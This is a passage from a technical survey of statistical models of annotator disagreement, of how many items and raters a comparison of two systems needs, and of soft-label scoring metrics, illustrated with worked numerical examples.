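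$$P(\text{true label of item } i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}} .$$

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example with two labels, which we can call "toxic" and "harmless". A fifth of all items are toxic.

| Rater | Says "toxic" if the item is toxic | Says "toxic" if it is harmless | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | toxic |
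| 2 | 65% | 30% | toxic |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | harmless |

The weight for "toxic" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the weight for "harmless" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.11 that the item is toxic, although two of the three raters said it was.

In practice, nobody knows the confusion matrices in advance. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes, and uses it to estimate each rater's matrix. It then uses the matrices to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. With enough comments, it would detect that Finn often calls harmless comments toxic, and give little weight to his "toxic" votes but more to his "harmless" ones. A rater who says "toxic" 90% of the time regardless of the comment would have no influence.

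### Adding the difficulty of items

Dawid and Skene's model treats all toxic comments as equally easy to recognise. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty in a model called GLAD. For items with two possible labels, the probability that rater $i$ labels item $j$ correctly is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rater's ability and $\beta_j$ is larger for easier items. A rater with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time on an item with $\beta$ = 3, but only 57% of the time on one with $\beta$ = 0.3.

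Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 raters labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority voting. (The paper gives the ratio of good raters to bad ones as 25 to 1, but this is probably reversed, because a majority vote among so many good raters would almost never fail.) They also used 160 real photographs, which raters labelled as showing either smiles of enjoyment or social smiles. GLAD matched the experts' labels on 125 of these and majority voting on 115.

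GLAD is related to item response models, which examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) adds two more features of an item: how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easy it is to guess. For rating scales, a common version is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = q_i - s_j - \tau_k ,$$

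where $q_i$ is the item's quality, $s_j$ is the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from score $k-1$ to score $k$.

Differences in raters' severity can be enough to make agreement look very low. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored 148 submissions of creative proposals, and their mean scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Alpha was close to zero, yet the correlations between raters' scores for the teams were between 0.35 and 0.55. A model can correct for severity even when raters score different items, as long as the items overlap enough to compare the raters. *VetScore* (2026) used such a model to combine people's ratings of how harmful a false veterinary claim could be. Newer versions, such as the one in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), also estimate how consistent each rater's severity is.

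All these models assume that each item has one true label or level of quality, so they treat ambiguity as difficulty. GLAD would classify "Maria told Joan that she had won the prize" as a hard question with a hidden right answer.

### Linked scores for items, raters and labels

CrowdTruth does not assume one true label. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, give each item, rater and label a quality score from 0 to 1, based on how much raters agree. An item's score is

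$$Q_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} w_i\, w_j\, \text{sim}_{ij}}{\sum_{i \ne j} w_i\, w_j},$$

where $w_i$ is the quality of rater $i$ and $\text{sim}_{ij}$ is the similarity of two raters' labels for that item. A rater's score rises when they agree with others, and agreement on clear items counts most. The scores depend on each other, so the calculation starts with every score at 1 and repeats until they stop changing.

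CrowdTruth can tell the two invented projects apart. In both, the last three comments start with a score of 0.33, because one pair of raters out of three agrees. Ana, Ben and Cleo are equally reliable, so these comments stay at 0.33 in their project. In the other project, Finn's quality falls to 0.25 after one round, while Dan's and Eva's fall only to 0.64. If we leave out the label scores for simplicity, the comments' scores then rise to 0.56, so CrowdTruth attributes part of the disagreement to Finn instead of the comments.

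Finn may not deserve it, since a thoughtful rater with a minority view also disagrees with everyone. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) point out in *NUTMEG* that CrowdTruth does not model where disagreement comes from. Their model gives each group of raters its own correct label for every item and assumes that members give this label unless they are careless. In simulations with a 20% minority, its estimates of raters' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model with one correct label per item for everyone.

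However, the simulated raters fit the model's main assumption, that careful members of a group always agree. In D3CODE, people disagreed nearly as much within a region as between regions. If the groups were regions, the model would wrongly classify much of the disagreement within them as carelessness.

### Five parts of a label

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter combine these ideas. In their model, the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ depends on five things:

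$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}) .$$

| Part | Meaning | Example from judging offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_j$ | Shared truth | Almost everyone takes a direct threat as offensive |
| $\delta_{ij}$ | The rater's own interpretation | One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does |
| $\beta_j$ | Difficulty of the item | Without context, nobody can tell whether "Oh, that's just perfect" is sarcastic |
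| $\rho_i$ | The rater's general tendency | A rater who considers sarcasm offensive often fails to notice it |
| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | Momentary noise | A tired rater misses an insult they would normally catch |

Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, in which four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs, explained their labels and later judged everyone's explanations. Chew and colleagues counted a label as wrong by the standard of a shared truth if it differed from the consensus, meaning the label with the most accepted explanations. They counted it as wrong by the rater's own standard if that rater later rejected their own explanation for it.

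Raters had 9.05 times the odds of deviating from the consensus on ambiguous items as on clear ones, but only 0.68 times the odds of self-rejection. The estimates imply that a typical rater had about a 6% chance of deviating on a clear item and 35% on an ambiguous one, and about an 8% chance of self-rejection on a clear item and 6% on an ambiguous one. Chew and colleagues conclude that raters saw their own choices on ambiguous items as coherent even when others disagreed.

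These two results follow partly from how the researchers defined ambiguity, because the definition uses the same judgements. An item was ambiguous if raters accepted explanations for more than one label. Suppose three raters choose "neutral", with explanations that others accept, and the fourth chooses "contradiction". If the fourth rater later stands by that label, the item becomes ambiguous, with one deviation and no self-rejection. If all four reject the explanation for "contradiction", the item counts as clear and has a self-rejection. Every item with two accepted labels must also contain at least one deviation, since only one label can be the consensus. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of ambiguity shows where errors cluster, not what causes them.

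The estimate of momentary noise has a similar weakness. Measuring this noise requires repeated labels from the same rater, which VariErr doesn't have, so the researchers coded each label twice, first by whether it matched the consensus and then by a rule that also used the explanation. The difference between the two codings can't show whether a rater would give a different answer on another day.

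### Does the evidence favour individual truths?

Chew and colleagues conclude that this task is closer to having a separate truth for each rater than a single truth shared by all. Their main test models 7,710 judgements to estimate how much the acceptance of an explanation depends on the item, the rater who wrote the explanation, the person judging it and the pairing of those two people. The shares below are not in the paper and rely on the usual convention that a model of this kind has an unexplained variance of $\pi^2/3$, or 3.29.

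| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | 21% |
| Item | 0.94 | 17% |
| Pairing of rater and judge | 0.23 | 4% |
| Rater who gave the label | 0.02 | under 1% |
| Unexplained | 3.29 | 58% |

By the paper's own rule, if truths are individual, the variances for raters and for pairings should be much larger than the variance for items, but both are much smaller. If the truth is shared, the variance for items should be much larger than all the others, but the variance for judges is larger.

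The paper also counts large differences between judges as a sign of individual truths. But a lenient judge accepts more explanations than a strict one, whatever label the explanations support. This difference is a general tendency ($\rho_i$) and doesn't show that the two judges interpret particular sentences differently ($\delta_{ij}$). The model has no separate term for how a given person interprets a given item, so any such effect is mostly in the unexplained 58%, mixed with slips.

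The pairings are weak evidence too. Four of the 16 pair a rater with themselves, and if people accept their own explanations more readily than other people's, that alone would make the pairings vary. Chew and colleagues point out that two people may also agree because they share a bad habit, such as relying on how many words the sentences have in common.

Four people are also too few to estimate how much strictness varies among judges in general. Even if we knew exactly how strict each of the four was, a 95% confidence interval for the estimated variance of 1.16 would run from about 0.4 to 16. The data show that some items divide people more than others and that these four judges differed in strictness, but not that the task is closer to individual truths.

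### What data can separate the causes?

If raters label overlapping sets of items, researchers can separate a rater's severity from the difficulty of the items. To separate a lasting interpretation from a slip, they also need the same person to judge the same item again, after enough time to forget the first answer.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers met medical criteria. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation and the criterion 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. They had no repeat judgements by the same physician on the same case, and they note that they can't tell how much of the unexplained variation comes from stable opinions about particular cases and how much from inconsistency.

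The model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained variation includes both disagreement between physicians and differences on which they agree, such as one answer meeting a criterion that another fails. Physicians disagreed about 22% of the time. By a rough calculation, this disagreement accounts for 61% of the total variation, so more than a quarter of the unexplained variation must come from real differences between the answers.

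In *Consistency is Key* (2023), by Abercrombie and colleagues, sixteen raters labelled 50 divisive items from each of four language tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. Two different raters disagreed 33.3% of the time, and the same rater's two labels differed 25.8% of the time. If memory didn't affect the repeat labels, only about 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points came from lasting differences between people, and the other 25.8 came from raters' inconsistency with themselves.

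Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using these two rates to classify items. If people disagree with each other but not with themselves, the item is probably subjective. If they also disagree with themselves, it is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters are careless. But when two specialists sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories had no significant relation to either rate. The specialists also agreed poorly with each other, so it is unclear whether the method or the check failed. Repeated labelling can show that a label is unstable, but finding out why takes further evidence, such as the explanations in VariErr.

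### Changing the task to find the cause

Researchers can also change one thing about a task and see whether disagreement falls. They could try supplying missing information, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was unclear or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Where the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the rate was only 13.4%. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the disagreement, and cases with missing information may differ in other ways.

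*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested such changes directly. Its raters marked a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. If one person accepts anything from 0.2 to 0.4 and another anything from 0.6 to 0.8, they disagree, and both are fairly sure. If both accept anything from 0.1 to 0.9, they are unsure but don't disagree. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. The disagreement measure is based on how much the ranges overlap, with a correction because wide ranges overlap more often by chance.

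Crowd raters judged the similarity of 50 word pairs from WordSim-353 and the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments. Some saw only the items, and others also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the message a comment replied to. Another set of raters received extra guidelines, written by people who had discussed their disagreements. One guideline restored the original WordSim-353 rule that antonyms are similar.

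Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the most ambiguous tenth of the word pairs and by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the tenth of the word pairs with the most disagreement and by 11.2% for the same tenth of the comments. Guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity in the most ambiguous items, and context didn't significantly reduce disagreement in the items with the most disagreement.

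A tenth of 50 items is five, and items chosen for extreme scores usually score lower when new people judge them, even if nothing else changes. Chen and Zhang didn't repeat the original task with new raters, so this effect may explain some of the improvement. But new raters judged the items in both cases, so this effect doesn't easily explain why only the matching remedy worked.

A remedy for one problem could also make the other worse. Guidelines made the most divisive word pairs more ambiguous, perhaps because they gave raters more aspects of similarity to consider. When Chen and Zhang simulated applying the matching remedy to each of the worst items, average ambiguity and disagreement across all items fell slightly, but not significantly.

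### Why a shared bias stays hidden

None of these methods can detect a bias that all raters share. In the formula from Chew and colleagues, the shared truth $\mu_j$ and the difficulty $\beta_j$ are both properties of the item. If every rater makes the same mistake on an item, the labels look exactly as they would if the mistaken answer were correct.

In the quiz, nine of ten raters named Sydney as Australia's capital. If the tenth named Canberra, and Dawid and Skene's model estimated that each rater is right 80% of the time, the odds in favour of Sydney would be $4^8$, or about 65,000 to 1. This assumes that the two cities were the only options and were equally likely beforehand. On a quiz full of such questions, the model would also rate the person who knows the answers as the least reliable of the ten. CrowdTruth would lower that person's score too, and NUTMEG would record "Sydney" as the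 group's truth. In Chen and Zhang's method, a shared bias could produce narrow ranges that overlap almost perfectly, which would look like a clear item with no disagreement.

Coarse scales can also hide differences that every rater notices. Designers can see how coarse a scale is from the number of answers the form allows, but the form doesn't show whether raters share a bias.

GLAD can use outside evidence because researchers can fix the true labels of items whose answers they know. To reveal a bias, those items must include some where the bias would lead raters to the wrong answer. For example, raters who favour long answers will look highly accurate if the longer answer is correct in every known item, so the set also needs long answers that are wrong.

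## How many items and raters does a comparison of two systems need?

Chance errors, unlike a shared bias, shrink as an evaluation grows, but every extra rating costs money. A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 items, or 20 for each of 50. With $N$ items and $K$ raters per item, the team needs $N \times K$ ratings, so at a fixed budget, more raters per item means fewer items.

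Researchers studying different kinds of comparison give conflicting advice on how many raters each item needs. Some have proved that one rater per item is best, while others have found that even ten are too few.

### Other items or other raters

Suppose raters score two chatbots' answers to the same questions, and chatbot A leads chatbot B by 0.2 points on average. A might lose that lead with different questions or different raters. The re-collections of WordSim-353 tested only the effect of changing the raters, since they kept the same words.

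The usual significance test estimates how much one chatbot's lead over another would vary with a different set of items. Researchers reduce each item's ratings to one value, such as the mean gap between the chatbots, and base the estimate on the spread of these values. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) object that nearly all such tests ignore variation in the responses to each item.

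If every item has different raters, their errors add to the spread between items, so the test accounts for them. The test fails when the same people rate many items. Someone who dislikes system A's style will mark it down on every item, and the test treats those ratings as independent evidence against A.

A simple model of the gap between two mean ratings separates these effects:

$$\text{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK} .$$

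Here $\sigma_I^2$ is how much the true gap varies between items, $\sigma_P^2$ is how much raters vary in their general preference for one chatbot, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variation between single ratings. $R$ is the number of different raters. If every rater rates every item, the usual test leaves out the middle term, which doesn't shrink as the number of items grows.

### Reliable items, imprecise comparisons

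If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the mean of five raters a reliability of (5 × 0.4)/(1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2/2.6, or about 0.77. Twenty raters would raise it to 0.93.

Five raters per item therefore look much better than one, but not for comparing two systems on a fixed budget. The table shows the results of this formula and the one for the variance of the gap, using a budget of 1,000 ratings. It assumes that people have no general preference for either system, and that $\sigma_I^2$ is 0.8 and $\sigma_E^2$ is 1.2, which gives one rater a reliability of 0.4.

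| Raters per item | Items | Reliability of an item's mean | Standard error of the gap between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.77 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.131 |

Collecting more ratings per item on fewer items makes each item's mean more reliable but the comparison less precise. The reliability of item means matters more if the team wants to know which questions a chatbot answers badly.

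The calculation assumes that new items are free. If preparing an item costs as much as $c$ ratings, the best number of raters per item is

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_I^2}} ,$$

or one, if the formula gives less than that. With the variances above and items that cost as much as ten ratings, the best number is about four.

### A proof in favour of one label

The same reasoning applies to answer keys. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) considered two systems that sort items into two categories, and raters who are each right more than half the time. They proved that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate system. They expect this to hold for small budgets too, and found no exception among nearly five billion combinations of settings.

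Errors in the answer key shrink the measured gap between the systems. If raters are right 80% of the time, a true gap of 10 percentage points becomes 6 on average, because a wrong label gives the point to the system that answered incorrectly. A majority vote of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the measured gap by 32%, to 7.9 points. But on the same labelling budget, the team can label only a third as many items, which increases the random error by about 73%.

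*Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) also favoured single labels. In its experiment with real raters, using one rater per item required the least labelling to identify the better of two systems, whether the improvement was large or small.

One label per item may not be best if new items are expensive, or if raters make more mistakes on the items that only the better system gets right. A team that wants to know a system's exact accuracy, rather than which system is better, may also need more labels per item. Even when one label per item is best, Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several for a small initial sample, to find unclear instructions before the main collection.

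### Simulations in favour of more raters

Homan and colleagues reached a very different conclusion. They had no dataset with enough raters and items to test every combination, so they simulated one in four steps:

1. For each item, the program draws a mean rating and a spread from distributions that resemble a real dataset.
2. It draws $K$ human ratings from the item's distribution, and $K$ outputs for system A from the same distribution, so A imitates the raters perfectly.
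3. It draws $K$ outputs for system B after moving the item's mean up or down by a random amount, which can be no larger than a chosen limit.
4. It compares the systems and repeats the process thousands of times, including runs that mix the outputs of A and B to show what chance alone would produce.

One measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between a system's mean output for an item and the raters' mean. With 1,000 items, a significant difference on this measure required at least 25 raters per item. That is 25,000 ratings, far more than most test sets have.

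The third step explains much of this result. B's outputs are too high on some items and too low on others, so its overall average is about the same as A's. B is worse only because it misses the raters' mean on individual items, and researchers can't see this until they know those means precisely.

Suppose single ratings and outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program moves B's means by up to 0.1. With one rating and one output per item, the average error is 0.226 for A and 0.230 for B. With 100 ratings and 100 outputs per item, it is 0.023 for A and 0.054 for B. More ratings per item therefore reveal a difference that is almost undetectable with one. They would not have this effect if B's outputs were 0.1 too low on every item and the researchers compared average scores.

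The figure of 25 is not a general rule. In simulations based on a large collection of toxic comments, with mean absolute error as the metric, the smallest sufficient budget was 500 ratings when B's means moved by up to 0.2, 2,000 when they moved by up to 0.1, and 10,000 when they moved by up to 0.05. The best number of raters per item was 50 when the means moved by up to 0.2 and 100 in the other two cases.

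Homan and colleagues also counted wins, the share of items on which A came closer than B to the raters' mean. They concluded that this measure benefits more from extra items, because a small change in the two errors often leaves the same system ahead. Their detailed results support this mainly for large gaps between the systems, but when B's means moved by up to 0.1, 100 raters per item were best for counting wins in six of the seven datasets.

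### When the labels are categories

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated labels that are categories instead of numbers. For accuracy against the most common label, one or two raters per item were best on four of five sets of real labels. For total variation, which measures how far a system's distribution of answers is from the raters', the best number of raters per item ranged from 40 to 240.

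Accuracy became a much less reliable way to identify the better system when each item had more raters. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings in total, the better system had the higher accuracy in 86% of runs with one rater per item, but in only 23% with 250 raters for each of ten items. The worse system's occasional errors disappear in a majority vote over many outputs, so the two systems probably tied in many of the runs where the better one didn't score higher.

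Some of the "best" designs would make poor benchmarks. For one question about job-related tweets, the best design under total variation had 250 ratings in total and 240 raters per item, enough for only one tweet. Such a design can work in a simulation where B has the same kind of fault on every item, but it can't show whether a real system fails on sarcasm, dialect or any other kind of tweet that the benchmark left out.

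Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise these results as a choice between more items for measuring accuracy and more raters for measuring the range of opinion. They also warn that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. For accuracy, however, most of the simulations favour fewer raters per item.

### Following the same raters across items

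Both simulators assume that ratings of different items are independent, as if each person rated only one item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues removed this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026) by resampling real ratings. In one version, they drew new raters for each item. In another, they drew one panel of raters and used their labels for every item, so a strict rater stayed strict throughout.

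They tried both versions on DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations in which every rater judged every conversation. Under mean absolute error, both versions needed at least 1,000 ratings, but following the raters changed the best design from 25 conversations with 40 raters each to ten conversations with 100 raters each. When the gap between the systems was smaller, following the raters also raised the number of ratings needed from 1,000 to 2,500.

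The rise from 40 to 100 doesn't necessarily mean that each item needs more raters. In this design everyone rates every item, so adding people also adds ratings per item. A crowd project can instead give 100 people ten different items each and collect only one rating per item. This makes $R$ equal to 100 in the variance formula without reducing the number of items.

Pandita and colleagues also did not test any number above 100, so the best number could be higher. Because DICES has only 123 raters and 350 conversations, the simulated datasets often contain the same raters or conversations several times.

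Batches of items had a similar effect. In the toxicity data, the same few people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. Keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed under mean absolute error from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20. Under accuracy, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500, but one rater per item remained best.

### Stable rankings in translation

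Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied this question using real differences between systems. Professional translators marked errors in 181 documents as translated by 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems (each count includes a human translation). Three people rated each document, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies from subsets of the ratings.

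The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs of studies in which the second study confirms the first. Suppose the first study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. The second study confirms this only if A is again ahead of B and C is again ahead of D, though these leads need not be significant. One reversed pair of systems is enough to fail, so the measure is sensitive to systems of similar quality.

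The largest gain came from giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater. For German, this roughly doubled the probability compared with assigning translations at random. Suppose one rater's scores are a point higher than another's. If the lenient rater happens to get 60% of A's translations and 40% of B's, A gains an undeserved lead of 0.2 points. If each rater scores both systems on the same documents, the leniency cancels out.

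Riley and colleagues also compared one rating per document with two ratings for half as many documents. One rating per document gave more stable rankings in both languages.

For German, rankings were more stable when all raters did equal amounts of the work, but for Chinese they were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed more about the overall ranking than pairs of German raters did (a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.69), but less about single documents (0.29 against 0.40). Two Chinese raters who each saw many documents would therefore reach much the same ranking, while raters who saw only a few might not. Riley and colleagues recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training.

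Rescaling each rater's scores to the same mean and spread also helped, mostly in studies that had not grouped the translations or shared the work equally. Since this is done after the ratings are collected, it can partly make up for poor study design.

These raters were experts, and no document had more than three of them, so the study can't show what 20 untrained raters would add.

### Why the advice conflicts

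The main reason is the choice of measure. Riley and colleagues compared average scores, and Dorner and Hardt compared accuracy. Errors on individual items partly cancel in both measures, so researchers don't need a precise estimate of the right value for any single item. Mean absolute error and total variation compare a system with the raters on each item before averaging. Noise in an item's ratings then counts as distance between the system and the raters, and adding items can't remove it.

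The size of the gap matters for the same reason. In one of Homan and colleagues' datasets, on hate speech, the best number of raters per item under mean absolute error was 1 for the largest gap, 10 for the middle one and 100 for the smallest. Noisy ratings hide small errors but not large ones. When the metric is a difference in average scores, a smaller gap requires a larger budget but does not change the best way to divide it.

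The researchers also treat disagreement differently. Dorner and Hardt assume that the majority of the whole crowd is right, so they treat a minority label as noise. In the simulations that favour many raters, a system should instead reproduce the crowd's split. A system that labels a comment "toxic" 60% of the time matches a crowd that splits 60 to 40, but researchers can't recognise such a split from one label, or even five.

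Accuracy can also depend on whether the target is the majority's label or an individual's. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves that a single rater's label is best for estimating how useful a classifier is to individuals, and that larger panels can rank classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose system X differs from the majority on two comments that split raters 60 to 40, and system Y differs on one comment that all raters label the same way. X makes two errors against the majority labels and Y makes one, but a randomly chosen person would agree with X on an average of 1.8 of the three comments and with Y on only 1.2.

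### A plan for a small evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot gives better answers than its old one, and has money for 1,200 ratings. In each rating, one person reads both chatbots' answers to a customer's question and scores each from 1 to 5. The company would switch if the new chatbot scored at least 0.2 points higher on average. It has 540 suitable questions.

Planning the comparison starts with a pilot of 200 ratings, in which 20 people each judge 10 of 40 questions, so that every question has five raters. The pilot can reveal unclear instructions and gives rough estimates of the three variances. Inel and colleagues also propose drawing 100 panels of each size from such data to find the smallest size at which alpha hardly varies. This shows how many raters are enough for a stable alpha, but not how many are enough for a stable comparison of systems.

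Suppose the pilot gives the same variances as before, 0.8 between items and 1.2 between single ratings, plus a variance of 0.05 in people's general preference for one chatbot. The company can then compare ways of using the other 1,000 ratings.

| Questions | Raters per question | People | Standard error | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 50 | 0.062 | 90% |
| 500 | 2 | 10 | 0.088 | 62% |
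| 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.101 | 51% |

The first plan uses all 500 remaining questions and asks 50 people to judge 20 each. Collecting the same number of ratings from only ten people would reduce administration slightly but lose much of the precision. Using ten raters per question would be worse still. It would make sense if the company wanted to predict how customers' opinions divide on each question, but the company would then need a different measure and a new calculation.

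Each person scores both answers to a question, in random order, and everyone does the same amount of work. The significance test should resample people as well as questions. The company should fix the number of ratings in advance, because a team that keeps adding ratings until the result is significant will often find a difference that isn't there.

More raters can't make up for questions that don't resemble what customers ask, a rating form too coarse to record the difference, or a panel recruited from the wrong population. They also can't remove a bias that raters share, such as giving longer answers an extra 0.2 points. If the two chatbots are equally good but the new one writes longer answers, this bias will make the first plan show a significant improvement about 90% of the time. With twice as many questions, ratings and people, that rises to more than 99%.

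## How should a system be scored when raters disagree?

A team can collect enough ratings and still not know what a good output is for an item on which raters disagree. Researchers compare outputs with the majority label, the soft label, a list of defensible labels or each rater's own label, and the choice can change which of two systems scores higher.

### One item, four scores

Suppose the premise is "A man in a suit runs after a departing train" and the hypothesis is "The man is late for his train." Six of ten raters choose "neutral", because he may be chasing a thief. Three choose "entailment", because people who run after trains have usually missed them. One chooses "contradiction" after misreading "departing" as "arriving".

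System A gives "neutral" a probability of 1. System B gives "entailment" 0.5, "neutral" 0.4 and "contradiction" 0.1. In the table, $P_k$ is the share of raters who chose label $k$ and $Q_k$ is the system's probability for that label. $D$ is the set of defensible labels, here "neutral" and "entailment". For each of the $R$ raters, $y_r$ is the rater's label and $\hat{y}_r$ is the system's prediction of it.

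| Score | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 1 if $\arg\max_k Q_k = \arg\max_k P_k$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap with the soft label | $\sum_k \min(P_k, Q_k)$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Credit for any defensible label | 1 if $\arg\max_k Q_k \in D$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of each rater's label | $\frac{1}{R}\sum_r \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_r = y_r]$ | 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 |

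A wins on the majority label, B wins on the soft label, and they tie if any defensible label earns credit.

B's score on individual raters depends on whether it can tell them apart. Suppose it predicts "entailment" for five people, "neutral" for four and "contradiction" for one. If it matches these labels to people as well as possible, it gets nine right. If it assigns them at random, it gets 4.3 right on average, compared with six for A. Even a system that knew the exact split of 6, 3 and 1 would average only 4.6 right if it assigned the labels at random. A system that can't tell the raters apart therefore does best by predicting the majority label for everyone.

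The overlap score also rewards B for the 0.1 it gave to "contradiction", a label that came from one person's misreading. Without that label, the soft label is 0.67 for "neutral" and 0.33 for "entailment", and B's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07. Giving credit only for defensible labels avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide which labels are defensible, for example by having raters judge explanations, as in VariErr. This score is also lenient, since every system gets full marks on an item where all three labels are defensible.

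### Measuring the distance to a soft label

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, call the overlap "soft accuracy" and borrowed the idea from satellite imaging, where one patch of a picture may be part land and part water. It is closely related to the Manhattan distance:

$$\sum_k |P_k - Q_k| = 2\,(1 - \text{soft accuracy}) .$$

This gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. Another common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

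$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k} .$$

It is 0.24 for A and 0.03 for B, so it also favours B.

Entropy correlation measures whether a system is more uncertain on the items that divide people more. A system that gave "entailment" 0.6 and "neutral" 0.3 would have exactly the right amount of uncertainty about the man and the train, but would have swapped the two main labels. The measure is therefore useful for finding divisive items, but not for checking whether a system's answers are right.

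Soft accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare. If an average of 5% of raters call a comment toxic, a system that always outputs "harmless" with certainty has a soft accuracy of 0.95. Soft macro F1 gives every label equal weight. It calculates a score for each label $k$ and averages these scores:

$$F_k = \frac{\sum_i \min(P_{ik}, Q_{ik})}{(T_k + U_k)/2} ,$$

where $i$ runs over the items, $T_k$ is the sum of the raters' shares for label $k$ and $U_k$ is the sum of the system's probabilities for it. The same system scores 0.97 for "harmless" and 0 for "toxic", an average of 0.49.

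Kurniawan and colleagues tested 14 ways of training a system on six datasets. Training on soft labels or on every rater's separate label worked best across the scores. They also compared the scores with people's preferences, and one of their soft scores correlated most strongly, though only modestly. In the version published in June 2026, they conclude only that soft micro F1, which equals soft accuracy when each rater picks one label, is among the best scores.

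### When a soft label comes from five raters

The most practical objection to soft scoring is that most datasets have too few raters to estimate a distribution well. Suppose 90% of a population would call a comment harmless, and five of them label it. One system predicts 0.9 for "harmless" and another predicts 1. Over many such comments, the average Manhattan distance from the raters' labels is 0.24 for the first system and 0.20 for the second, so the overconfident system scores better. This happens because all five raters say "harmless" on 59% of such comments, and a prediction of 1 then matches their labels exactly. With 100 raters, the distances are about 0.05 and 0.20, and the first system scores better. Soft accuracy has the same flaw because it can be calculated from the Manhattan distance.

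Squared error avoids this. If $p$ is the population's share, $\hat{p}$ is the share among $n$ randomly chosen raters and $q$ is the system's prediction, then

$$E\left[(\hat{p} - q)^2\right] = (p - q)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n} .$$

The last term is the same for every system, so few raters make the scores noisier but don't favour overconfident systems. Designers with five raters per item should therefore prefer squared error to the Manhattan distance.

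### The 2025 shared task

The third Learning With Disagreements competition scored systems on how well they predicted soft labels and individual raters' labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's four datasets and the 15 teams' results. For unordered labels, the organisers measured the Manhattan distance between each system's prediction and the soft label, and the system's error rate in predicting individual raters' labels.

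For rating scales, the measure was the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. If all raters give a reply 1 out of 6 for sarcasm, a prediction that they all give 2 is one point away and a prediction that they all give 6 is five points away. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases. For predictions of individual ratings, the error was the average distance from the real rating, divided by the scale's range.

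The table compares the best result with a baseline that gives every item the most frequent answer in the training data. A lower distance is better, but distances cannot be compared between datasets.

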